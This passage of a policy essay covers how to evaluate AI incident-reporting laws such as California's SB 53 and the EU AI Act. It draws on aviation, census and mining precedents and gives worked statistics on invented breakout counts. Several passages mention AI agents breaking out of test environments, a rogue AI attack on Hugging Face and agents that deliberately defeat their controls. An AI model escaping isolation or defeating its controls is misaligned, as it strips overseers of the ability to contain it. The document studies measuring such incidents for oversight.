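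NASA's staff first group all reports of the same event, because they could not reliably match duplicates once the identifying details were gone. They then return the name strip to the reporter, remove other identifying details and destroy the original. NASA says that by the time the programme had received 1.4 million reports, it had never revealed a reporter's identity.

People clearly trust NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Reports rose from about 400 a month early on to 8,841 a month in 2023. The increase doesn't show that flying became more dangerous, and the FAA warns that researchers should not generally use ASRS reports to determine trends. NASA doesn't verify the reports, and many people who see an incident never file one.

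The public database is also selective. It contains only about 7% of the reports received, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. Expert reviewers choose the reports, and NASA (2017) lists types of event that staff always code in full, including near mid-air collisions and loss of control, so these events will look more common in the database than they are. Until 1995, staff also removed each aircraft's make and model, so researchers can't use the earlier records to test whether a safety rule for one type of aircraft worked.

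ASRS is a good model for learning about hazards, and NASA supports the people who use its data. It publishes its coding scheme, and in May 2026 it asked users who process its files automatically how a planned database change would affect them. But ASRS protects individuals in a very large workforce. An AI company is much easier to identify, so copying ASRS would sacrifice the data needed for evaluation and still not hide the company's identity. An ASRS-style channel makes more sense for AI companies' employees.

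To estimate incident rates, NASA built a separate survey of pilots. According to the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, the survey team drew its sample from the FAA's register of pilots, partly to stay independent of industry groups and unions, and aimed for 8,000 completed interviews with airline pilots. In 2007 NASA refused to release the results, partly because they might damage public confidence in airlines and the airlines' business. It published an edited version after members of Congress objected. Before any results are known, a law should settle who can publish them, so that the decision does not depend on whether they are embarrassing.

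### Confidential company records in research data centres

The US federal statistical research data centres keep the kinds of detail that ASRS removes, but restrict who can see them. The Census Bureau runs about thirty of these centres with other agencies, universities and research organisations. A researcher proposes a project, and every agency that supplied the data has to approve it. The researcher must also pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Breaking the oath can lead to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The records stay on government computers, and staff check every table and estimate before the researcher can take it away.

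Because the identifiers are preserved, researchers can follow the same workplace for decades. The Census Bureau's longitudinal business database begins in 1976 and covers most private workplaces with employees. Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson used nearly 1.2 million confidential factory records from 1972 to 1993 and found that stricter air-quality rules lowered productivity by about 2.6% at polluting plants that stayed open. They could not have made that comparison with published industry totals, because the rules varied by county and changed over time.

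The main drawback is that approval can take many months. Projects that use the Census Bureau's own data also have to benefit its programmes, not just answer the researcher's question. For AI, keeping a standing group of approved researchers would be faster than vetting a new team after every policy.

The usual output checks would also need changing. Staff normally refuse to release results based on a handful of companies, which would block almost every study of frontier developers. An AI centre could release the estimated effect as a percentage, with its uncertainty, and withhold the underlying counts. A result such as "incidents fell by 30%, with a range from 10% to 46%" reveals much less about a company than its monthly agent-hours do. If only one developer was affected, readers will know which, and lawmakers have to accept this in advance.

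### What SB 53 and EU law allow

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. Only staff with "a specific need to know" may access the reports about internal use. The Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Researchers are not on that list, although the last category might include a state statistical unit.

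The legislature justified secrecy by saying that publishing the reports might endanger people or make an incident harder to contain. That is a good reason not to post them online, but a weaker reason to keep a vetted researcher from reading the report on a two-year-old incident in a secure room, because the response to the incident should be over by then.

The anonymised annual summary due from 2027 must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It covers the incidents the Office has reviewed. The Office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public, so the total could rise just because staff had time to read more public reports. The Office could avoid this by giving separate totals for incidents reported by developers and by the public.

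There may be few incidents to summarise at first. GovAI reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. If the first summary covers only one or two incidents, anonymising them will be nearly impossible, and the Office may have to leave out most of the details.

SB 53 gives researchers some useful public data. If a large developer materially changes its safety framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which helps researchers date changes in company policy. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they have to describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The statute has no similar retention rule for incident logs.

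CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists proposals from November to shorten the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and to require disclosure of the compute that developers use to automate AI development, but it lists no route for researchers to get access. Another proposal would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, from a surcharge on audit fees. If the state builds it, CalCompute could also host a secure research centre.

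In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They may request only data strictly necessary for their tasks, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. An official could reasonably read this as a duty to delete baseline data before evaluators can use it. The Commission should therefore establish that evaluating the Act is one of those purposes, by amendment if necessary.

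The EU's Digital Services Act already offers a model for research access. National regulators vet researchers who want internal data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. The AI Act has no equivalent for incident reports.

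### The case against broad access

Trade secrets are the most obvious concern, especially in a ledger of training runs. Martinez (2025) points out that SB 53's right to redact covers only published documents, and that developers often hold other companies' information under non-disclosure agreements. A leak could therefore harm firms that never filed a report. But most of these secrets lose value quickly. If researchers get access to compute plans after a year or two, rivals will usually have already seen the resulting models.

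Security concerns last longer, because a description of how an agent escaped might still help an attacker years later. Evaluators usually need only the date, the type of incident and the safeguards that were active, so the authority can keep the description in a separate file with tighter controls.

Companies also worry about lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who warned that incident reporting could lead to litigation. A representative of the Future Society, a non-profit, replied that a well-designed system reduces the risk, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. That argument should reassure careful companies, but not one whose reports show that it ignored a warning.

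Companies may report less if they fear the consequences. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reports from voluntary briefings, in which a developer might tell officials about a new capability or early test results. Developers would probably give fewer briefings if researchers could see them later. Researchers would lose little if the briefings were left out of their files, since briefings don't follow consistent definitions.

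Separating the statistical body from the enforcer answers much of the remaining objection. Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. SB 53 doesn't separate the two roles. The Office can pass incident reports to other state agencies, and the attorney general, who enforces the law, can also receive the reports and pass them on.

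US census law shows how strictly statistical reporting can be separated from enforcement. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand a paper company's own copies of its census returns. Congress responded the next year by making such copies immune from legal process. An AI law could do the same for returns that report agent-hours, monitoring effort and counts of minor incidents to a statistical body. Companies would still report serious incidents to the authority that has to act on them. Courts would also need to keep their access to the original logs, because otherwise a company could protect damaging evidence by including it in a return.

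This arrangement needs an exception for emergencies. If statistical staff find that an agent is attacking a hospital, they can't wait for a research project to finish. ASRS already sends de-identified warnings to organisations that can fix a hazard. When the danger is imminent, the AI body should also be free to identify the developer.

### Analysis plans filed in advance

Researchers with good access can still mislead people by trying many analyses and publishing the most striking. Suppose a team has four outcomes, such as breakouts and near misses, and tests each with five choices of period or exposure, making 20 tests. If the policy had no effect and the tests were independent, the team would have a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of finding at least one result significant at the 5% level. Real tests would overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

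In a pre-registered study, researchers file a dated plan before they see the outcome data. For an AI policy, the plan should name the main outcome, the unit of exposure, the comparison group, the months covered and the statistical test. It should also specify how to treat withdrawn models and late reports, since those decisions can change an estimate as much as the choice of test can. The researchers can run other analyses later if they label them as additions.

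A secure centre can enforce preregistration better than a public registry can. Its staff know when a researcher first opened the records and which code ran afterwards, so they can confirm that the researcher wrote the analysis plan before seeing the data. The centre should publish the plan when it approves the project and the main result when the project ends, even if the result is null. Developers could ask the centre to remove a trade secret, but neither they nor the authority should be able to block an unwelcome finding.

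Plans are a weaker safeguard when researchers already know about the events they will study. A researcher who now writes a plan to study OpenAI's August 2026 pause knows that more incidents came to light in September, and may choose which months to study with that in mind. Researchers can still file plans to study the Illinois audits before they begin in January 2028.

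## A worked evaluation with very few developers

The numbers in this example are invented. Eight frontier developers have been reporting for two years when a law starts requiring stricter isolation of agent test environments. The law applies to only three of them, because the other five run their tests outside the state that passed it. All eight keep reporting for two more years. Each report describes one confirmed breakout, harmful or not, and the authority has removed duplicates.

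| | Before the law | After the law | After ÷ before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three affected developers | 60 reports in 120 million agent-hours (0.50 per million) | 72 reports in 240 million (0.30 per million) | 0.60 |
| Five comparison developers | 40 reports in 100 million (0.40 per million) | 64 reports in 200 million (0.32 per million) | 0.80 |

Reports per hour fell by 40% at the affected developers, but they also fell by 20% where the law did not apply, perhaps because newer models behave better. If the affected developers' rate would have fallen by the same proportion without the law, it would have dropped to 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 per million hours. It actually dropped to 0.30, so the law's estimated effect is a 25% fall (0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75). The authority received 72 reports from these developers after the law, compared with the 96 it would have expected at a rate of 0.40.

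To see how much of this could be chance, suppose that breakouts happen independently. The counts then follow a Poisson distribution, and the natural logarithm of a count n has a variance of about 1/n. The variances of the four counts add up:

standard error = √(1/60 + 1/72 + 1/40 + 1/64) = 0.267

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction on the logarithmic scale. This means dividing and multiplying the estimate by about 1.69, which gives a range of 0.44 to 1.27. The law could have cut reports by more than half or raised them by about a quarter, so the result is no evidence that the law failed. The smallest count, the comparison group's 40 baseline reports, contributes about a third of the variance, so a longer baseline period for that group would narrow the interval most.

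By the same arithmetic, a test for parallel trends could detect only a large difference in trends here. If each group's baseline reports were split evenly between the two years, the gap between the groups would have to change by a factor of more than 2.2 from one year to the next to be statistically significant.

### Correcting for the reporting share

Auditors then search the developers' logs. They find that the affected group reported 50% of its breakouts before the law and 75% afterwards, while the comparison group stayed at 50%. The rise in the share had hidden part of the law's benefit:

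corrected estimate = 0.75 × (0.50 ÷ 0.75) = 0.50

Estimating the true number of incidents from the reports gives the same answer. The affected group's 60 reports before the law imply 120 breakouts, and its 72 reports afterwards imply 96, so its true rate fell from 1.00 to 0.40 per million hours. The comparison group's true rate fell by 20%, from 0.80 to 0.64. The same percentage fall would have given the affected group a rate of 0.80 and 192 breakouts without the law, so the law seems to have prevented 96.

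If the auditors knew the shares exactly, the interval would run from 0.30 to 0.84, or between about 30 and 135 breakouts prevented. They have only estimates, though, and each share adds its own variance:

variance from one audited share = (1 − share) ÷ (n × share)

Here n is the number of incidents the auditors used to estimate that share. Suppose they used 100 for each group in each period, nearly all of them minor incidents that are not in this study. Estimating the four shares then adds 0.033 to the variance of 0.071 from the counts, and the interval widens to between 0.27 and 0.94. With 50 incidents per share, the interval would be 0.24 to 1.04, and the evaluators could no longer rule out that the law had no effect.

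Using minor incidents also assumes that developers report them as readily as they report breakouts. If the affected group's share for breakouts had risen only to 60%, the corrected estimate would be 0.63. But an audit method that overstates every share by a tenth leaves the estimate unchanged, because the estimate depends only on the ratios between shares.

### Treating developers as the unit

The Poisson interval treats breakouts as independent. But one faulty tool can cause several breakouts at the same company, and a new safety chief or a new model can change a company's breakout rate for a year. If this clustering doubles the variance of the counts, the interval runs from 0.24 to 1.05 before allowing for audit error, and from 0.22 to 1.14 after allowing for it with 100 audited incidents per share.

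Nobody knows in advance whether the variance doubles, so it is better to look at how much developers actually differ. The invented totals break down as follows, with the last column corrected for the reporting share:

| Developer | Before | After | After ÷ before | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (affected) | 30 in 60 million hours | 27 in 120 million | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| B (affected) | 20 in 40 million | 30 in 80 million | 0.75 | 0.50 |
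| C (affected) | 10 in 20 million | 15 in 40 million | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| D | 10 in 20 million | 11 in 40 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| E | 6 in 20 million | 18 in 40 million | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| F | 9 in 20 million | 10 in 40 million | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| G | 8 in 20 million | 14 in 40 million | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| H | 7 in 20 million | 11 in 40 million | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Researchers often handle clustering with "cluster-robust" standard errors. These would work badly here because they would estimate the variation among affected developers from only three companies. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a treatment with no effect and 100 comparison units. A test using these standard errors should give a false positive 5% of the time, but it did so 22% of the time with three treated units and 84% of the time with one.

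One alternative is to assume that all eight developers' changes have the same spread. A standard t-test on the logarithms, with every developer counting equally, then gives an estimate of 0.53, an interval from 0.27 to 1.04 and a p-value of about 0.06. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the law had no effect.)

A permutation test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Researchers pretend that the law applied to a different three developers, recalculate the estimate, and repeat this for every possible set of three. There are

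8! ÷ (3! × 5!) = 56

such sets, including the real one. In the corrected data, A, B and C have the three largest falls, so no other set gives a lower estimate and the p-value is 1/56, or about 0.018. A test that counts differences in either direction gives 2/56, because one other set is further from zero on the opposite side. Without the correction for reporting, 13 of the 56 sets do at least as well as the real one, for a p-value of 0.23.

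The p-value of 1/56 is also the smallest this test can give when the law covers three of eight developers, even if the law eliminated breakouts altogether. If the law covered only one of the eight, the minimum would be 1/8. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that a test with one treated unit needs at least 20 comparison units to reach the 5% level. In an industry with six developers, the lowest possible minimum is 1/20, which requires the law to cover exactly three of them.

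Such coarse results depend on details that would hardly matter in a large sample. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, warns that two common ways of calculating the p-value can differ noticeably when there are few reassignments. For example, if researchers leave the real assignment out of the count, the p-value here is 0/55 rather than 1/56. *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026) smooths the distribution of the reassigned estimates, so that the p-value depends on how far the real estimate lies from the others as well as on its rank. This makes better use of the data, but the sample of developers is still very small.

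The test is exact only if the law was equally likely to cover any three of the eight developers, and legislatures don't choose companies at random. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) still calls permutation tests a useful benchmark, because a result that looks unremarkable even under random assignment isn't strong evidence of an effect. Small developers also have noisier changes, so a test that mixes them with large ones will produce too many false positives when the law covers the small ones.

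Hagemann (2018) reports in *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* that one method works well with as few as three treated and three untreated clusters. But the method is meant for clusters that each contain a lot of data, and developer E had only six baseline reports. When a single developer is affected, researchers can instead compare the change with that company's own past variation, but this requires a long and fairly stable history, which frontier developers don't have.

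Alvarez and colleagues suggest reporting the p-values from every method whose assumptions seem reasonable. The largest is a cautious summary, and here it is the t-test's 0.06, which doesn't yet account for audit error. An evaluator could fairly conclude that the law probably reduced breakouts, with a best estimate of a halving, but that the true effect could be much smaller. That conclusion depends heavily on the audits, since the unadjusted reports showed very little.

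### How many incidents a study needs

Evaluators can work out before a law starts whether they are likely to detect its effect. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. The formula for comparing two rates appears, for instance, in a trial of water treatment in Ethiopia, *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children*. For a before-and-after comparison with equal exposure, it reduces to

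baseline incidents needed = 7.85 × (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)²

where r is the rate after the policy divided by the rate before it, and 7.85 combines the 5% significance level with the 80% power.

| Fall in the rate | Baseline incidents needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 47 |
| 30% | 148 |
| 20% | 353 |
| 10% | about 1,490 |

Other approximations give 46 to 49 baseline cases to detect a halved rate, and about 350 to detect a 20% fall. *Implementation of a children’s hospital-wide central venous catheter insertion and maintenance bundle*, a study of hospital infections, separately calculated that it needed 141 baseline cases to detect a 30% fall, close to the 148 in the table.

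Road safety engineers have long faced this problem. In an exercise from Texas A&M University's *Topic 11 Study Design* (2021), a site had 61 crashes in three years and then 29 in two years. The annual rate fell by 29%, but the fall is not statistically significant.

These are minimums, because they assume that there is no trend and that incidents are independent. A comparison group removes a shared trend but adds the noise in two more counts. With the invented case's numbers of reports, evaluators would have an 80% chance of detecting the law's effect only if it cut reports by a little more than half. To detect a 25% cut reliably, they would need about 1,600 reports instead of 236.

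If developers differ in how they respond, collecting more hours from each of them helps only up to a point. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the number of clusters needed in each group as

c = 1 + 7.85 × [(r₀ + r₁) ÷ y + k² × (r₀² + r₁²)] ÷ (r₀ − r₁)²

Here r₀ and r₁ are the rates without and with the policy, y is the exposure in each cluster, and k measures how much the true rates vary between clusters, as a fraction of their average. As y grows, the first term in the square brackets shrinks towards zero, but the second doesn't change. If k is 0.5, detecting a halved rate takes at least 11 developers in each group, however many hours their agents run. If k is 0.25, it takes at least four. Comparing each developer with its own baseline reduces the relevant variation by removing lasting differences between companies, but differences in how their rates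 change remain.

*A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* also describes this limit. With five clusters in each group, a trial can't reach 80% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation if more than 7.9% of the total variation lies between clusters, however large the clusters are.

A study with very few units can still detect an effect if each unit supplies many events. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* describes a plan to introduce a new way of working in six hospital units at different times. The planners expected about 4.5 emergency calls per unit per month, or 270 in total over the baseline period. In their simulations, the study had 80% power to detect a 25% fall in calls if all six units had the same rate. If the rates differed, the detectable fall was 18% when the units with fewer calls started first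 and 30% when the busier units did. Lawmakers who plan to stagger a reporting duty could run a similar simulation before choosing which developers go first.

### Getting more from the same companies

**Finer units.** Comparing test environments instead of companies adds less information than the number of environments suggests, because environments at one developer share staff, software and models, so their outcomes resemble each other. The usual correction divides the number of environments by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number at each developer and ρ is the share of variation in outcomes that lies between developers. With 100 environments at each of eight developers and a ρ of 0.05, the 800 environments provide about as much information as 134 independent ones. With 1,000 at each, the 8,000 are equivalent to about 157. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*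 warns that enlarging each cluster, here a developer, brings limited gains when the number of clusters is fixed.

Units smaller than a company are much more useful if the rule varies within a company, as it would if a lottery decided which test environments it covered. When a law covers whole companies, an evaluation should count each company as one unit.

Combining reports from several governments helps if it adds developers. If six of sixteen developers were covered instead of three of eight, there would be 8,008 possible assignments instead of 56. Combining California's reports with New York's would add almost nothing, since the same companies file in both states. Adding developers from other countries would be useful if they filed under the same definitions, which governments would have to agree on years in advance.

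**Bayesian priors.** A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, which states how plausible different effects were before the study. Suppose the prior is centred on no effect, with a 95% chance that the law's effect is between halving and doubling the rate. Combining this prior with the corrected estimate and its audit error gives an effect of 0.69, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.09 and a 94% probability that the law reduced breakouts. A more optimistic prior, equally wide but centred on a 30% fall, gives an effect of 0.58 and a 99% probability of a reduction.

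An official may find a probability more useful than a verdict of "not significant". But in a small study the result depends heavily on the prior, so researchers should publish the prior before they see the data and also show the results under a sceptical prior. Bayesian methods don't save much data collection either. *Planning sample sizes for before-after accident comparisons* (2012) finds that full Bayesian models of road crashes need roughly the same sample sizes as conventional models.

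**Intermediate outcomes.** The isolation law is supposed to make developers close network connections, which should keep agents from getting out and so reduce attacks on outside systems. Inspectors can measure the first step directly. If they found an open connection in 80 of 200 environments before the law and 20 of 200 afterwards, the drop would be clear without a subtle statistical test. Evaluators would still need the comparison developers to show that the law caused it.

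If this step shows that environments were no better isolated, any fall in breakouts probably had another cause. A good result would show that developers changed their practice, but not that anyone is safer, because an agent may find a route that the inspectors didn't check.

### Near misses as a substitute for harm

The invented study was possible only because it counted every reported breakout, whether or not anyone was hurt. If about 5% had hurt someone and the study had counted only those, the four counts would have been around 3, 4, 2 and 3, and the interval would have run from about a tenth of the estimate to about ten times it.

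Counting near misses gives evaluators more events to analyze, but this helps only if near misses are related to serious harm. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, an early writer on workplace safety, proposed that for each major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers often infer that reducing the small events will reduce the large ones in proportion. Critics reply that small and large events can have different causes, so preventing the small ones may not prevent the large ones.

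In one of the larger tests, Yorio and Moore (*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, 2018) followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. The table gives the factor by which the odds of a death rose for each additional incident.

| Incident in the previous year | Alone | Adjusted for hours worked and the other incident types |
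| --- | --- | --- |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Injury needing medical treatment, no lost days | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |

Events without injury only weakly predicted deaths, and much of the unadjusted relationship arose because larger mines have more of both. The result also depended on how the researchers measured severity. Mines that lost more than 100 working days in total had 17 times the odds of a death compared with mines that lost none, or 2.7 times after adjusting for hours worked.

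Yorio and Moore could do this only because every mine had a permanent identification number and reported its hours worked each quarter. The accident file left out mines without accidents, so they used the register of active mines to add those mines with a count of zero. An AI authority with the same kinds of records could check within a few years whether developers with more near misses go on to have more harmful incidents.

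Even a type of near miss that predicts harm well can be a bad measure of a policy's effect on harm. Suppose that 95 of 100 breakouts come from careless configuration and 5 from agents that deliberately defeat their controls, and that only those 5 could do serious damage. A law that prevents 90 of the careless ones and none of the others cuts breakouts by 90% without reducing the risk of serious damage. Researchers should therefore estimate the effect separately for each cause and level of severity, for example by separating trivial breakouts from those in which an agent reached an outside system.

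Reporting is also a bigger problem for near misses than for harm. A practitioner's paper from the chemical industry, *gains getting near misses reported*, estimates that about 100 near misses occur for each accident, but notes that many companies record fewer than one. This implies that those companies record less than 1% of near misses, so the share could change a lot. Near misses that software logs automatically are a much safer choice than those an employee must report on a form.

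### Why catastrophes are beyond this method

These designs can't evaluate a law's effect on the events that worry people most. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and a law halves it. Evaluators would most likely see none in the two years before the law and none in the two years after, whether or not the law worked. Reaching the 47 baseline events needed to detect a halving would take about 2,350 years. A single catastrophe wouldn't show that the law had failed, because one could still happen under an effective law. A severe enough catastrophe would also leave no later period to compare.

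What researchers can do is break the risk into steps:

annual risk ≈ breakouts per year × chance that a breakout reaches a critical system × chance that nobody stops it in time

This works as an approximation when the risk is small. Reports can show whether a law changed the first number. Estimates of the other two have to come from simulations, deliberate attack exercises and expert judgement, which are weaker evidence. Halving breakouts halves the risk only if the other two numbers stay the same. If the remaining breakouts involve more capable agents that are twice as likely to reach a critical system, the risk hasn't changed. A legislature may still be right to pass a law against catastrophes, but it will have to justify it by reasoning about how the law works.

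### A checklist for a proposed regime

The US Federal Highway Administration advises evaluators of road safety projects to estimate either how many sites they need or how small a change they could detect with the sites they have. Legislators can ask for the same calculation while a bill is in draft. The result would have been discouraging for SB 53, which did not cover even the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

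California's recently signed AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News. The state could ask these auditors to estimate reporting shares. But the safety standards California proposed in November would apply to all AI companies, which would leave no comparison group unless the state staggers the start dates.

A "no" to either of the first two questions below is usually harder to fix later than a "no" to the others. Officials can still arrange researcher access after a law takes effect, and auditors can check old logs if developers have kept them.

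| Question | What a good answer looks like | California, late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did reporting start before the duty? | At least a year, preferably two, under one definition | Since January 2026 for incidents SB 53 covers; no mandatory reports of the newly reportable ones |
| Do developers report exposure, including in quarters without incidents? | Agent-hours by model version and setting | Not among the required fields |
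| Does anyone outside the duty also report? | Several developers, or environments that start later | No obvious group |
| Do harmless breakouts during tests count? | Yes, with the cause and the reason no harm followed | Mostly not; the proposals would widen reporting |
| Can researchers link incidents to developers, versions and dates? | Permanent identifiers in every file | Not among the required fields |
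| Will auditors measure the reporting share before and after? | The same method each time, with 100 or more incidents per estimate | No known plan |
| Are there enough incidents? | About 50 baseline reports to detect a halving, 350 for a 20% fall, more with a comparison group | The first annual total may be close to zero |
| Are there enough developers? | At least 20 possible assignments, so that a p-value of 0.05 is attainable | Only one assignment if the duty covers everybody at once |
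| Does anyone measure the steps between the rule and the harm? | Inspections of the safeguard itself, before and after | Possible through the proposed independent testing |
| Can researchers see developer-level records and publish an unwelcome result? | Secure access and an analysis plan filed in advance | No dedicated route |
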